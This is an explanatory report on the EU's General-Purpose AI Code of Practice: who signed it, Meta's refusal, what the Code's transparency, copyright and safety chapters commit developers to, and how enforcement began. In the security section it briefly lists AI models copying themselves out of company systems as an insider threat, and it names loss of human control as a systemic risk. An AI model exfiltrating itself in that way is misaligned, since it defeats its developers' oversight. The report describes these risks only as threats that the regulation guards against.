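# Why mid-tier AI developers signed the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice and Meta refused

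## What developers were asked to sign, and who signed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie chatbots and image generators. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 and invited developers to sign. Developers that sign and follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the artificial intelligence law that the EU adopted in 2024. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, the Canadian developer Cohere and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, publicly refused to sign.

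In the summer of 2025, developers deciding whether to sign the Code were choosing how to prove that they complied with the AI Act. The decision did not change their legal duties, because the Act binds every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. Meta still had to comply after refusing to sign, as Kroet noted in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

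### The duties in the AI Act

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as quoted by the British law firm EM Law (2025). The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping. Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission added an indicative threshold. A model meets it if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, images or video.

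The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies whether the company charges for the model or gives it away, as the French law firm UGGC Avocats explains in *AI Act*. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if its changes are significant, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Commission officials expected very few such cases, TechInformed reported in August 2025.

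Article 53 applies to every provider. It requires technical documentation of the model, information for companies that build the model into their own products, a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and a public summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, as the news site Arab 48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

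Under the Act, a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and it has a significant impact on the EU market. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the law currently presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The provider must notify the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these companies, without delay.

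Article 55 then adds a second layer of duties. The provider must

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (organised attempts to find its weaknesses and ways to misuse it);
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- document serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and the hardware on which it runs against attack.

Whether or not it has signed the code, a provider that breaches its duties under either article risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is higher.

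### How the Code was written

Article 55 of the Act requires a provider to evaluate its model, but doesn't specify which tests to run or how to decide that a risk is low enough. Article 56 therefore gave the AI Office the job of getting a voluntary code written to supply such details.

That work started in July 2024. The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to lead it. They held three rounds of consultation, received more than 1,600 written submissions and drew on 40 workshops. The Commission counts over 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and the member states, while *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) counts nearly 1,000 stakeholders. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and other developers who would later have to decide whether to sign took part.

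The experts released drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. They were supposed to finish in May 2025. The final text came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply.

It has three chapters, each with its own authors:

- **Transparency** offers every provider a standard form for documenting its model.
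- **Copyright** offers every provider practical measures for the copyright policy that Article 53 requires.
- **Safety and Security** describes how to manage systemic risks, and is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

The Commission says the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance.

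### The timetable

Developers had little time to decide. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the AI Office issued its invitation on 17 July 2025 and announced that it would publish the names of signatories on 1 August. Deloitte's *The GPAI Code of Practice* dates the guidelines on who counts as a provider, and of what, to 18 July. Meta announced its refusal the same day.

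Accounts differ on whether 1 August was a deadline. Kroet reported that companies with a model already on the market needed to sign before then. The European Commission, in its questions and answers on signing, only asks these companies to sign before then and lets any provider sign at any time. Several companies joined months later, which fits the Commission's account. Meta can therefore still reverse its refusal, and signatories can withdraw at any time.

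The duties of Articles 53 and 55 began to apply on 2 August 2025 to models that reached the market from that date. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. A developer weighing the Code in July 2025 therefore had two years to bring its existing models into line, but its next release had to comply at once. Because two models from the same company can have different deadlines, interpreting any Commission action still requires knowing when the model reached the market.

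The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules for the first year, until its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The date for enforcement against providers of general-purpose models did not change. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which are legally binding demands for documents and answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Arab 48 reports that they included Chinese companies. No major Chinese developer has signed the Code, so the requests illustrate that the duties apply without a signature.

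### Who signed

Most of the companies that had to decide whether to sign do not build the leading models. In this report, "mid-tier developer" means any developer of general-purpose models other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The term has no legal standing, and it refers to a company's place in model development rather than its size. It therefore includes Microsoft and Amazon, which are among the largest companies in the world and sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, but have not led the field with models of their own. It also includes Meta, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, and the Chinese developers.

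The table shows where the main developers stood on 9 September 2026, going by the European Commission's list of signatories.

| Position | Developers | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, with no chapter excluded on the list | **Leading developers:** Anthropic, Google, OpenAI. **Mid-tier:** AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Amazon, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER | By carrying out the Code's commitments |
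| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI | By the Code for systemic risk; by other adequate means for transparency and copyright |
| Not on the list | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others | By other adequate means throughout |

Eighteen of the 21 names in the first row are mid-tier developers, but they have little else in common. They include Microsoft and Amazon as well as Fastweb, an Italian telecoms operator, and Black Forest Labs, a German start-up that makes image generators.

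The companies in the first row also differ in what they took on. A provider that neither has nor plans a model with systemic risk can leave out the Safety and Security chapter, or sign it voluntarily and name the models it will cover. The Commission's list does not show which of the smaller companies did so. A developer whose models all fall below the systemic-risk threshold may have signed only the Transparency and Copyright chapters. A developer with a model trained with more than 10^25 operations faces the heavier duties even if it is not among the leaders.

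The evidence for the last row is stronger for Meta, which announced its decision, than for Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, which are included only because they are absent from the list. The Commission publishes a signature only if the signatory agrees, so a company could have signed without being listed, though nothing suggests that any did. TechInformed noted in August 2025 that the list contained no Chinese companies.

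### How the list has changed

Press reports on 1 August 2025 put the number of signatories at 26. That matches the number of names on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) three days later. It excludes xAI, which the Commission mentions separately because it signed only one chapter. Counts that include xAI are one higher, which explains some of the small differences between sources.

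The list of signatories grew slightly at first. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, a newsletter of February 2026, put the total at 29, including xAI. The European Commission's list in April 2026 also had 29 signatories. By then, Black Forest Labs and LINAGORA, a French open-source software company, had joined, and an entry for "re-inventa" had replaced one for "Re-AuditIA". This may be a change of name, but the Commission does not explain it.

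Between April and August 2026 the list shrank by a quarter. On 1 August, the day before the enforcement powers took effect, the European Commission showed 21 names plus xAI. AI Studio Delta was new. Eight had gone:

- Accexible
- AI Alignment Solutions
- Cyber Institute
- Euc Inovação Portugal
- Humane Technology
- Lawise
- re-inventa
- Virtuo Turing

The Commission has published no reasons for these departures, and several explanations are equally plausible. The timing is consistent with small firms withdrawing before the Commission could fine them, which the rules permit. Some of the firms may never have had a model that fell under Articles 53 and 55, because the Commission accepts signatures from "potential future" providers, and either they or the AI Office may have removed their names before enforcement. A firm could also have stayed a signatory and asked the Commission to stop publishing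 its name. None of the eight was a well-known model developer, and every large company that signed in the summer of 2025 was still listed a year later, so the fall from 26 to 21 is weak evidence that the signatories were losing confidence in the Code.

Meta had still not signed the general-purpose AI code on 9 September 2026, more than five weeks after enforcement began. Reports that Meta has signed "the EU AI Act code" refer to a different document, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which covers the marking and labelling of AI output, a separate duty under Article 50 of the Act. Meta confirmed in July 2026 that it would sign the labelling code. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented the decision as a continuation of labelling work the company began in February 2024. By 18 November 2026 the labelling code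 had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission, including a Greek news site, the National Bank of Romania and Lufthansa. Meta's signature on that code does not commit it to anything on model documentation, copyright policy or systemic risk.

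## What a signature commits a developer to

A developer signs the Code by completing a signatory form and emailing it to the AI Office. The European Commission says the person who signs should have the authority to bind the company, as a senior executive would. A developer may leave out chapters, as xAI did, but it then cannot rely on the Code for the duties those chapters cover.

Signatories did not need to have every measure in place on the day they signed. The AI Office accepted that some, such as the cybersecurity measures, would take time. Because the Code had only just come out, it said it would treat signatories still working on them as acting in good faith. A company that signed in July 2025 can hardly use the same argument in late 2026.

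A signatory may withdraw at any time, and the Commission names no notice period or penalty in its answer on withdrawal. A signature does not cover future versions of the Code. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. It will send any new version to the signatories and invite them to sign again. The Commission has not explained what effect an earlier signature would have if a company declined to sign the new version.

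### The legal character of the Code

The Code is not a contract. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version* (2025) describes it as a "non-binding set of guidelines". If a signatory failed to deliver a report that the Code calls for, the Commission could fine it only for breaching the AI Act. In practice, a broken commitment is hard to separate from a breach of the Act, because the signatory has told the Commission that it complies by following the Code. If it breaks a commitment, it loses its main evidence that it has met the corresponding legal duty.

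The Commission could find a signatory in breach of the Act even if it had carried out every measure in the Code, because the Code's opening objectives state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces that sentence with the full list of commitments. The copyright chapter also states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, which the courts interpret, so a publisher can still sue a signatory that has carried out every measure in the chapter.

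The strength of each commitment depends on its wording. A signatory must act on measures that use "will" or "commit" to keep its commitments, but it can decline those that signatories "are encouraged" to take, such as publishing a summary of their copyright policy.

The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025), counts 40 measures in the final text. Three are in the Transparency chapter and five in the Copyright chapter. The other 32 concern models with systemic risk, so most of the Code does not apply to a developer whose models stay below that level.

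### Transparency: one form and three readers

Two annexes to the Act already list what a provider's documentation under Article 53 must contain. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) combines those lists into a single form. A signatory must have all the information on the form ready when the model reaches the EU market, but may use its own layout. It must also update the documentation when the model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after release.

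The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* covers the model's size and design, its licence and intended uses, how the developer trained it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the work took. The suggested length is 20 words for the architecture and 400 for the main stages of training. The form has columns for the AI Office, the national authorities and "downstream providers" (companies that build AI systems on top of the model), but not for the public. Ticks in these columns show who may see each item.

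| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) | To two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not shown |
| Energy used for training | Shown | Shown | Not shown |
| Types of data source, such as web crawling or user data | Shown | Shown | Shown |
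| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Shown | Shown | Not shown |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |

Downstream providers should receive their part of the model documentation without having to ask. If they need more information to understand the model or meet their own duties under the Act, the signatory must respond within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. It must also publish contact details for such requests. The AI Office receives documentation only on request. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and may ask only for the items it strictly needs at that time. National authorities must go through the AI Office. Article 78 of the Act requires all these recipients to protect trade secrets.

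The annexes already require most of the content, so the chapter mainly adds procedure: a common layout, a deadline for replies and a period for keeping records. The Act's open-source exemption also applies to these measures, so some signatories don't have to follow them. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model need only document the modification.

### Copyright: crawlers, opt-outs and complaints

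EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, which includes collecting material to train a model, if they have lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not opted out by reserving their rights. The copyright policy that Article 53 requires must in particular cover detecting and respecting opt-outs. The Act does not specify which signals count as an opt-out or what the policy should say about anything else.

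The Copyright chapter requires a signatory to write its copyright policy as a single document and make named parts of its organisation responsible for it. Most of the detail concerns web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically. A signatory's crawlers must not get round paywalls or other technical barriers, and must stay away from sites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. They must also obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what they may not collect, and respect other machine-readable opt-outs once standards bodies have adopted them or rightsholders use them widely.

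Measure 1.3(4) requires the signatory to publish information on the crawlers it uses, how they treat robots.txt and what else it does to respect opt-outs. The signatory must also offer rightsholders a way to receive automatic notice of changes, for example through a web feed.

These rules cover only crawling that the signatory does itself or has others do on its behalf. If it trains a model on a dataset that a third party scraped independently, it can't cite the crawling measures to show that the data was collected properly, and whether the use was lawful depends on ordinary copyright law. This is a considerable gap for smaller developers that build on existing datasets, since signing does little to reassure anyone about where that data came from.

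The copyright chapter also requires signatories to adopt "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training material. They must forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against such uses in the documentation. The measure sets no acceptable rate of copying and prescribes no test, so two signatories could adopt very different safeguards and both claim to comply.

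Finally, the signatory must name a contact for rightsholders and accept complaints electronically. It must handle them diligently and "within a reasonable time", a looser standard than the 14-day limit for downstream providers. It may disregard complaints that are manifestly unfounded or repeat ones it has already answered. Where the chapter calls for proportionate measures, small companies can do less than large ones.

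### Safety and security: from risk assessment to release

The Safety and Security chapter turns the four broad duties of Article 55 into ten commitments. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial edition of the full text by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, includes a statement from the chapter's drafters. They assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties, but warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them behind the frontier, unless the Commission changed it. A mid-tier developer could therefore come under the heaviest part of the Code with a model that is large but not especially capable.

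The first commitment is to write a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on how the company manages systemic risk. The company defines tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, with at least one tier above the level the model has reached. It describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release, then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It must reassess the framework at least once a year.

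**Risk assessment.** Every signatory under this chapter has to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks itself. For each risk, it gathers outside information, tests the model, works out how the risk could lead to harm, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. The tests must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

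The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing a margin for error. If they are not, it cannot proceed and must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again. This is the most demanding promise in the Code because it can stop a release. But the Code does not define an unacceptable level of risk. Each company chooses its own criteria and justifies them to the AI Office, so how much the promise constrains a company depends heavily on how strict those criteria are.

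A signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the day of release. In it, the signatory must explain why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that conclusion would no longer hold. The report must also include the results of all relevant evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. Signatories must supply updates on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

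**External evaluation.** Article 55 requires evaluation without saying who should do it. The Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well. A signatory can skip this if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

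A signatory can skip both forms of external testing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. To make the comparison, the signatory needs detailed knowledge of the earlier model. Developers automatically have this for their own models, but a mid-tier developer cannot simply claim that its model is safer than a more powerful closed model from OpenAI or Google.

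**Security.** The signatory must protect its models against theft by outsiders and insiders. The Code describes the outside attackers as a group roughly as able as ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend on the operation. Insiders include disgruntled employees and AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. The listed protections include encryption, a register of every stored copy of the model, and background checks on staff. A company may substitute other protections that achieve the same ends.

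This commitment exempts any model less capable than at least one model that anyone can already download, which favours developers behind the frontier. It also ends once a developer makes its own model's parameters public, so the maker of an open-weight model only has to guard it before release.

**Incident reporting.** The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code replaces that phrase with deadlines, which run from the moment the signatory learns that its model was involved:

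| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to trigger the duty. The signatory then updates its report every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

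The chapter also requires the board to oversee systemic risk. The arrangement that the Code treats as sufficient includes at least one executive who monitors risk and does not also run research or products. Small and medium-sized companies can assign the board's oversight to a single member, shorten their model reports, and ask the AI Office for help in arranging external evaluation.

### Two developers compared

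Suppose a small company has trained a text model with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, and sells European software firms access to it. A large company has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold. Both use their own crawlers, neither publishes its model's parameters, and each signs every chapter relevant to it.

| | Small provider | Large provider |
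|---|---|---|
| Takes on | 2 commitments (8 measures) | 12 commitments (40 measures) |
| Sends to the AI Office unprompted | Nothing after the signed form | The framework, the model report, updates to both, and reports of serious incidents |
| Sends on request | Items from the documentation form | The same, plus detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards |
| Must publish under the Code | Contacts for documentation requests and for rightsholders, how to complain, and crawler information | The same, plus its criteria for choosing external evaluators, its procedure for reporting vulnerabilities and, where needed to assess or reduce risk, summaries of the framework and model report |
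| Must publish under the Act in any case | A summary of the training content | A summary of the training content |

The small provider could finish most of its work before launch by filling in the form, writing a copyright policy, configuring its crawlers and setting up two points of contact. After that, it would mainly have to keep the documents current and answer anyone who writes in. It may have no further contact with the AI Office unless the office asks for something. If the company released the model under a qualifying open-source licence, only the five copyright measures would apply.

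The Code affects when the large provider can release a model. The provider has to notify the Commission that the model meets the threshold, approve its framework in time, find external evaluators, and give them and its own staff enough time to work. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The company can decide whether the risks are acceptable and complete its report only after these steps, and the AI Office must have the report by launch. If the company later makes a deliberate change that undermines its safety case, such as giving the model new tools that materially increase what it can do, it must finish a new assessment before putting the changed version on the market.

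Many mid-tier signatories probably resemble the small provider. Signing commits such a company to a limited set of obligations, many of which the Act already imposes. A developer near the threshold has more to consider, because its next model could move it from the first column to the second.

### What outsiders can check

The copyright commitments are the easiest for outsiders to verify. If a crawler identifies itself honestly, a website owner can compare its published description with the visits in the site's server logs and see whether it obeyed robots.txt. A rightsholder can file a complaint and see whether the developer replies. Downstream providers can time how long a developer takes to supply documentation they request, but they cannot confirm that it is accurate.

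The public can see far less about safety. The AI Office receives the full framework, the model report and the incident reports, all under confidentiality rules. The public gets summaries at most, and the company may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A missing summary does not necessarily mean the company has broken the Code, which requires one only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and not for a model that counts as similarly safe as an earlier one, or safer.

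A failure would therefore tend to come to light indirectly. External evaluators might publish findings that contradict the company's summary, or an employee might go to the authorities. The Code lists not retaliating against such employees among the signs of a healthy risk culture. After a widely reported accident, outsiders could infer that an incident report was probably due, but not whether the company sent it on time.

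None of the three chapters sets out a procedure for expelling a signatory or creates a public register of broken commitments. The Commission's list of signatories is little help in identifying who has broken a commitment, because a name can disappear from it for several reasons, as the unexplained departures of 2026 showed. Anyone who treats a signature as proof of good conduct is mostly relying on the AI Office to read and act on what signatories submit.

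### How the Signatory Taskforce refines the wording

Much of the Code depends on terms such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "state of the art". The safety chapter's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most providers accept as best practice, so its meaning shifts as the field advances. The AI Office chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where it meets with signatories to settle how they should apply such terms. The taskforce dates from 2 February 2026, according to *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. Membership is optional, and BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories joined.

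The Signatory Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, 16 days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. One subject was Measure 3.5, which calls for "appropriate" monitoring of a model after release. It gives 11 examples of methods, from user feedback to rewards for people who find flaws. Signatories have to take the examples into account, but no single method is compulsory. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) records that the AI Office explained how analysis of real-world use can support monitoring and add to the tests done before release. The AI Office did not make any particular technique mandatory, but a signatory that ignores how people use its model would now find it harder to describe its monitoring as appropriate.

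The discussion of crawler information under Measure 1.3(4) changed less. The AI Office went over the duty to publish crawler details and automatically notify rightsholders when they change, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The automatic notices were already in the text that companies signed in July 2025, so the meeting reminded signatories of the commitment shortly before enforcement but did not enlarge it. The German trade publication Digital Magazin (2026) nevertheless presents the notices as starting now and describes the meeting as having real force.

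The Taskforce restricted signatories more on "marginal-risk" clauses, which appear in some developers' safety frameworks and let a company reconsider its own safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model first. The Code does not use the term, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and could try to include such a clause in them. The AI Office told the meeting that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. According to Digital Magazin, the Office expects strict evidence and procedures but has not yet settled on a method for judging whether a rival's model is less safe.

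The Taskforce cannot amend the Code, and a new text would need new signatures. Its discussions still matter because the AI Office chairs the group and supervises the companies in it. In the safety chapter, signatories also agree to interpret their commitments in line with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. A meeting report indicates what the AI Office will look for, though it is not formal guidance. The AI Office published its report of the July meeting on 3 August, the day after enforcement began. Meta and other companies outside the Taskforce could then read the conclusions, but they had no say in them.

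## What the Commission offers signatories and asks of everyone else

In section 5.1 of its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission offers developers that follow the Code more predictable supervision. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the AI Act with final authority, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. In July 2025, they were the best evidence a developer had of how the AI Office would treat it if it signed and if it didn't.

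### What the Commission promises signatories

The Commission's most concrete promise is that, when it enforces the rules on companies that follow the Code, it will focus on checking that they keep to it. It also writes that signatories will "benefit from increased trust" because they are open about the measures they take. The wording is definite, but the Commission attaches no procedure to it, so a signatory would have no way to show that it hadn't received this benefit.

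When it sets a fine, the Commission "may" treat the commitments a company has carried out as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. It does not give a percentage reduction or say which commitments would count most.

The table separates the firm statements in section 5.1 from the rest.

| Applies to | What the Commission states | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that follow the Code | They can use it to demonstrate compliance | Firm |
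| | Enforcement will focus on whether they adhere to it | Firm, with no detail on how often or how closely |
| | They will enjoy increased trust | Firm, with no defined effect |
| | Their fines could be lower | "May" |
| Companies that do not | They must report their measures to the AI Office | Firm |
| | They should explain how those measures meet the Act | An expectation |
| | They could do this through a gap analysis | An example |
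| | They could face more requests for information and for access to their models | "May" |

A company gets these benefits by following the Code, and only for the chapters it has accepted, so xAI can claim them only for systemic risk.

A focus on adherence changes what the AI Office asks first. To check how a signatory respects copyright opt-outs, for example, it can take the Code's copyright measures and ask whether the company's crawlers obey robots.txt and who handles complaints. With a non-signatory, it must first find out what the company does and then decide whether that is enough. The signatory can prepare its answers in advance, which is probably what the European Commission means when it promises "greater predictability and reduced administrative burden".

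The promise does not limit the number of checks or confine the AI Office to the Code. Under the guidelines, the Office monitors adherence to the Code as part of its wider task of monitoring compliance with the Act. Companies that build on a signatory's model can also complain to the Office that the signatory has broken the Act. Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry, whatever it had planned to focus on.

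The Commission's reason for trusting signatories also applies to some more than others. The AI Office learns a great deal from the reports of signatories with systemic-risk models. Small signatories file no such reports, so the Office knows little more about them than about small non-signatories and must rely mainly on their word.

Some campaigners want the EU to rely less on companies' word, even for the largest developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy. They and their co-signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament, point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example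 on computing power and evaluation results. If the Commission took that advice, increased trust would be less valuable to signatories than it appeared in 2025.

### Signing does not give a presumption of conformity

A presumption of conformity means that the law treats a company as compliant until someone shows otherwise. In paragraph 100 of its guidelines, the European Commission reserves this presumption for companies that comply with harmonised standards, which are technical standards developed at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission states expressly that adhering to a code does not create the presumption, though people often assume that it does.

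The difference would matter if the AI Office suspected a provider of testing its model inadequately. If the provider had followed a harmonised standard on testing, the Commission would have to presume compliance unless it could show otherwise. A provider that had followed the Code could offer that as evidence, but the Commission could weigh it against other evidence without presuming compliance.

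This gap may be narrower in practice than in law. The Commission and the AI Board have both judged the Code adequate, so the Commission would find it awkward to argue that a company had carried out every relevant measure and still fallen short. The Commission could more easily argue that the company had not really carried them out, especially where the Code uses words such as "appropriate", so a signatory's main protection is a good record of what it did.

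The Commission also describes the Code as a temporary tool for demonstrating compliance until harmonised standards are ready. If those standards are late or inadequate, the Commission may adopt its own common specifications through an implementing act, a form of binding EU rule. It may also approve the Code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU, though it does not explain in the guidelines what this would change for a company that had refused to sign.

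Harmonised standards will be open to every provider. A company that declines the Code and later complies with them would gain a stronger legal position than signatories have now. Even before then, the AI Office may consider whether a company has implemented relevant technical standards, whether or not it has signed the Code. The disadvantage of not signing is therefore greatest in the years before the harmonised standards arrive.

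### What a company must do if it does not sign

A non-signatory has to show that it complies with the Act by alternative adequate means. It must report its measures to the AI Office, and the Commission expects it to explain why they are enough. It can do so with a gap analysis that compares its measures with those in the Code.

Suppose a company with a model above the systemic-risk threshold takes this route. Its analysis might include three findings:

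- Its crawlers already obey robots.txt, as the Code requires, so it has nothing to justify.
- Its staff have ten days to report the theft of a model, while the Code allows five. It must argue that ten days still satisfies the Act, which requires a report "without undue delay".
- A separate team of its own employees evaluates its models, while the Code calls for independent outsiders as well. It must argue that this team can do the job that Article 55 requires.

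A gap analysis is only an example of how to explain compliance. A company that rejects the Code on principle could organise its explanation around the articles of the Act and never mention the Code. The AI Office would probably compare the company's measures with the Code anyway, since the Code is the only detailed text it has judged adequate, and the company would have lost the chance to present the differences in its own way.

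The Commission warns that non-signatories may receive "a larger number" of requests for information and for access so that the AI Office can evaluate their models, at any point in a model's life. It says the Office will understand less about how these companies comply, so it will typically need more detail, including on any changes to their models. The Commission does not say how many requests a signatory would receive, so outsiders cannot tell whether a non-signatory has received more.

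The AI Office expects proactive reports from every developer of a very advanced model that poses systemic risk, whether the developer follows the Code or complies by other means. A non-signatory doesn't have to follow the Code's reporting format and deadlines, but it must propose its own format that satisfies the Office. Its documents get the same trade secret protection as a signatory's.

### The missing yardstick

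A non-signatory's main legal risk is that it cannot know in advance which measures the AI Office will accept. In July 2025, Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, lawyers at William Fry, questioned how voluntary the Code really was. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, they warned of a two-tier system in which signatories that fell short could expect support, while non-signatories would face legal risk and closer scrutiny.

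The Commission's terms support part of this criticism. A non-signatory must demonstrate "adequate" means of compliance, but the Commission decides what is adequate, and section 5.1 gives no test. A company could spend a year building a risk-management system and learn only during an inquiry that the AI Office considers it too weak. A signatory can also misjudge what a measure requires, but it has an agreed text to argue from.

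The Act expressly allows providers to show compliance by means other than the Code, as the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines, citing Articles 53(4) and 55(2). Refusing to sign is therefore not in itself a breach. To fine a company that refused, the Commission would have to show that it had failed in one of its duties under the Act, and the Court of Justice could overrule the Commission's interpretation of that duty.

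How much guidance a non-signatory has depends on the duty. The annexes to the Act set out what model documentation must contain, and a Commission template for the public summary of training content applies to signatories and non-signatories alike. There is less guidance on copyright opt-outs, and least on Article 55, which covers models with systemic risk and where signatories can follow the Code's procedure for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. A non-signatory therefore runs a modest legal risk if it is small and a considerable one if it has a systemic-risk model.

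Public statements since enforcement began suggest that the Code is becoming the standard by which all developers are judged. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president in charge of technology, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have external experts test them. That requirement comes from the Code, not from the wording of Article 55. A comment at a press briefing is not a legal ruling, but if the AI Office reads the Act the same way, the imaginary company above that relies on its own employees for testing would struggle to persuade the office that it complies.

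Mätzler, a lawyer who advises providers, similarly writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. That second option is narrower than the Act's, which requires other means of meeting the law's duties and does not mention the chapters. Mätzler may have been using shorthand. But a developer that refuses the Code because it objects to particular measures should expect questions about them.

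### What the first-year leniency added

The Commission also promised signatories patience during the first year, but more firmly in one document than in another. In its answers on signing, the European Commission (2025) said only that it would "not necessarily" regard a signatory with unfinished measures as having broken its commitments. In its general questions and answers on the Code, it left out "not necessarily" and added that it would "not reproach" such signatories "for violating the AI Act".

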